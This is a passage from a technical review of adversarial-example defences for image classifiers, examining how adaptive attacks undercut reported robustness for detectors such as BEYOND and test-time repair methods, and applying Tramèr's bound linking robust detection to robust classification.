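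The figure is also too high to be a worst case. Under AutoAttack, which ignores the detector, those classifiers with BEYOND reached at most 84%. An attacker who knows the detector can also use AutoAttack, so a well-run informed attack should leave them at 84% or lower. Unless the classifiers or budgets differed, orthogonal PGD was the weaker attack in this test.

Differences in how attacks are counted may explain part of the gap. Bryniarski and colleagues count an attack as successful only if the image gets one particular wrong label. The figures that He and colleagues give for the four older detectors equal 100% minus these success rates, which suggests that they counted BEYOND's results in the same way. An undetected image with some other wrong label would then count as a success for the defence. This would also explain how robust accuracy can reach 94.5% when the most accurate of the four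 classifiers gets only 92.2% of clean images right.

### Defences that repair the image

Mao and colleagues' method, which adjusts an image to lower a contrastive loss before classifying it, is one of a group of defences that run an optimisation as they process each input. *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses* re-tested nine of these defences on CIFAR-10 with attackers who knew the whole procedure. Gradients can vanish or explode over dozens of repair steps, and random choices make each run different, so such defences are hard to attack even if they are not robust. The re-evaluation dealt with these problems by computing gradients as if the repair left the image unchanged, and by averaging over several random runs.

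Mao and colleagues reported 63.8% accuracy at a budget of 8/255. The re-evaluation measured 58.4%, compared with 59.4% for the hardened classifier without repair. The contrastive loss therefore added nothing against an informed attacker, and it made classification about 400 times slower. The accuracy of a method by Shi and co-workers, which also repairs images with a self-supervised loss, fell from a reported 51.0% to 3.7%. None of the nine methods improved much on its underlying classifier, and four made it slightly worse.

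These tests show that a self-supervised signal can respond clearly to ordinary attacks yet give no protection once the attacker takes it into account. Because the tests concern repair, they do not show how well the same loss would detect attacks.

One of the nine cases is also relevant to any defence tested with attacks made for a different model. The defence's developers made AutoAttack images against a hardened classifier and passed them to the defended model, which kept 60.9% accuracy. But AutoAttack returns the original image when it fails, and it often fails on a hardened classifier, so most of the "attacked" images were unchanged. The re-evaluation used an attack that changes every image, and accuracy fell to 52.2%.

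### Would a supervised encoder do worse?

A small test in the BEYOND paper comes closest to comparing the two kinds of encoder under adaptive attacks. BEYOND uses a separate self-supervised encoder, while Mao and colleagues' method takes its contrastive features from the supervised classifier. On CIFAR-10 with an ordinary classifier, robust accuracy under these attacks was 19.5% for BEYOND and 19.0% for Mao and colleagues' method. With a hardened classifier, it was 93.2% for BEYOND and 75.1% for Mao and colleagues' method. BEYOND rejects adversarial images while the other method repairs them, so the differences in accuracy can't be attributed to the encoder alone.

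Self-supervision may offer some advantage against informed attackers. Li and colleagues found that attacks on supervised networks transfer well to other supervised networks but poorly to self-supervised encoders. An informed attacker can therefore fool two supervised networks with nearly the same change to the input, but needs a more complicated change if the second network is self-supervised.

A simple model suggests how much more this costs. Suppose both networks are linear near the image, with gradients of length 1, and the attacker needs to move each of them by one unit. If $c$ is the cosine of the angle between the gradients, the smallest change that does both has $L_2$ length

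$$\sqrt{\frac{2}{1+c}} .$$

For two similar networks with $c=0.8$, this is 1.05, compared with 1 for fooling the classifier alone. For unrelated gradients, with $c=0$, it is 1.41, so the attacker needs 41% more budget. It reaches 2 only if the gradients partly oppose each other, at $c=-0.5$. Poor transfer can therefore stop an attacker who doesn't know about the detector almost entirely, but only modestly hinder one who does. If the self-supervised features are fragile, even this advantage could disappear, because a smaller change to the pixels would move the features by one unit.

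To measure the difference, one would run BEYOND with SimSiam and with a supervised ResNet-18, then attack both versions with both variants of orthogonal PGD at several budgets. The attack would need to be tuned separately for each version, since a badly chosen loss can make either one look robust.

### A robust detector implies a robust classifier

Without running an attack, readers can still check whether a claim about a detector is plausible. Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proves that anyone with a detector robust at distance $\varepsilon$ can build a classifier robust at distance $\varepsilon/2$. The classifier may be far too slow to use, but it needs no more training data than the detector did.

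In this proof, the detector is part of a system that either labels an image or rejects it. The system is robust on a clean image $x$ if it labels $x$ correctly and never gives a wrong label to any image within $\varepsilon$ of it. Now suppose an attacker supplies an image $\hat x$ within $\varepsilon/2$ of $x$. The classifier works as follows:

1. It passes $\hat x$ to the system. If the system gives a label, the classifier repeats it.
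2. If the system rejects $\hat x$, the classifier searches all images within $\varepsilon/2$ of $\hat x$ for one that the system accepts, and outputs the label of that image, $x'$.

The search cannot fail, because $x$ itself is within reach and the system accepts it. Whichever $x'$ the search finds, the triangle inequality gives

$$d(x,x')\le d(x,\hat x)+d(\hat x,x')\le \frac{\varepsilon}{2}+\frac{\varepsilon}{2}=\varepsilon ,$$

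so $x'$ lies in the region where the system never gives a wrong label. The classifier's answer is therefore correct. The search is what makes it slow, since a neural network offers no quick way to examine every image in a region.

Tramèr found that the claims for 12 of 14 published detectors implied a robust classifier far better than any that existed at the time. The Mahalanobis detector of Lee and colleagues implied at least 81% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 10/255, where the best classifier reached 59%. The claims could still hold if slow classifiers are easier to make robust than fast ones. Tramèr cannot rule this out, but the evidence suggests that robust classifiers are limited more by data than by computing power.

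For detectors that report error rates, Tramèr computes a lower bound on the implied accuracy by subtracting the false-positive rate, the share of missed attacks and the classifier's ordinary error rate from 100%. BEYOND's results against unaware PGD on CIFAR-10, at 8/255, give $100-5-17.2-8.5=69.3\%$. This looks plausible, since the best classifier in Tramèr's comparison had 79% accuracy at half that budget. Yet orthogonal PGD reduced BEYOND's accuracy to between 8% and 14% at 8/255. A claim can pass Tramèr's check and still be false, because the check only detects claims that are too good for current methods.

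The 94.5% with a hardened classifier is not believable as worst-case robustness at 8/255, because it would imply a classifier with 94.5% accuracy at 4/255, more than 15 points above the 79% that Tramèr lists. The robust accuracy of 80% to 88% at the smaller budget of 0.01 is more believable, because it implies a classifier with the same robust accuracy at about 1.3/255, and Tramèr lists 85% at 2/255.

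The theorem does not depend on the detector's internals, so the same check applies to supervised and self-supervised encoders. The appropriate benchmark may differ, however, because Tramèr's best CIFAR-10 classifier used no outside data, while an encoder such as DINOv2 was trained on a huge collection of other images. A strong claim for a detector built on DINOv2 would need a comparison with robust classifiers that had similar extra data.
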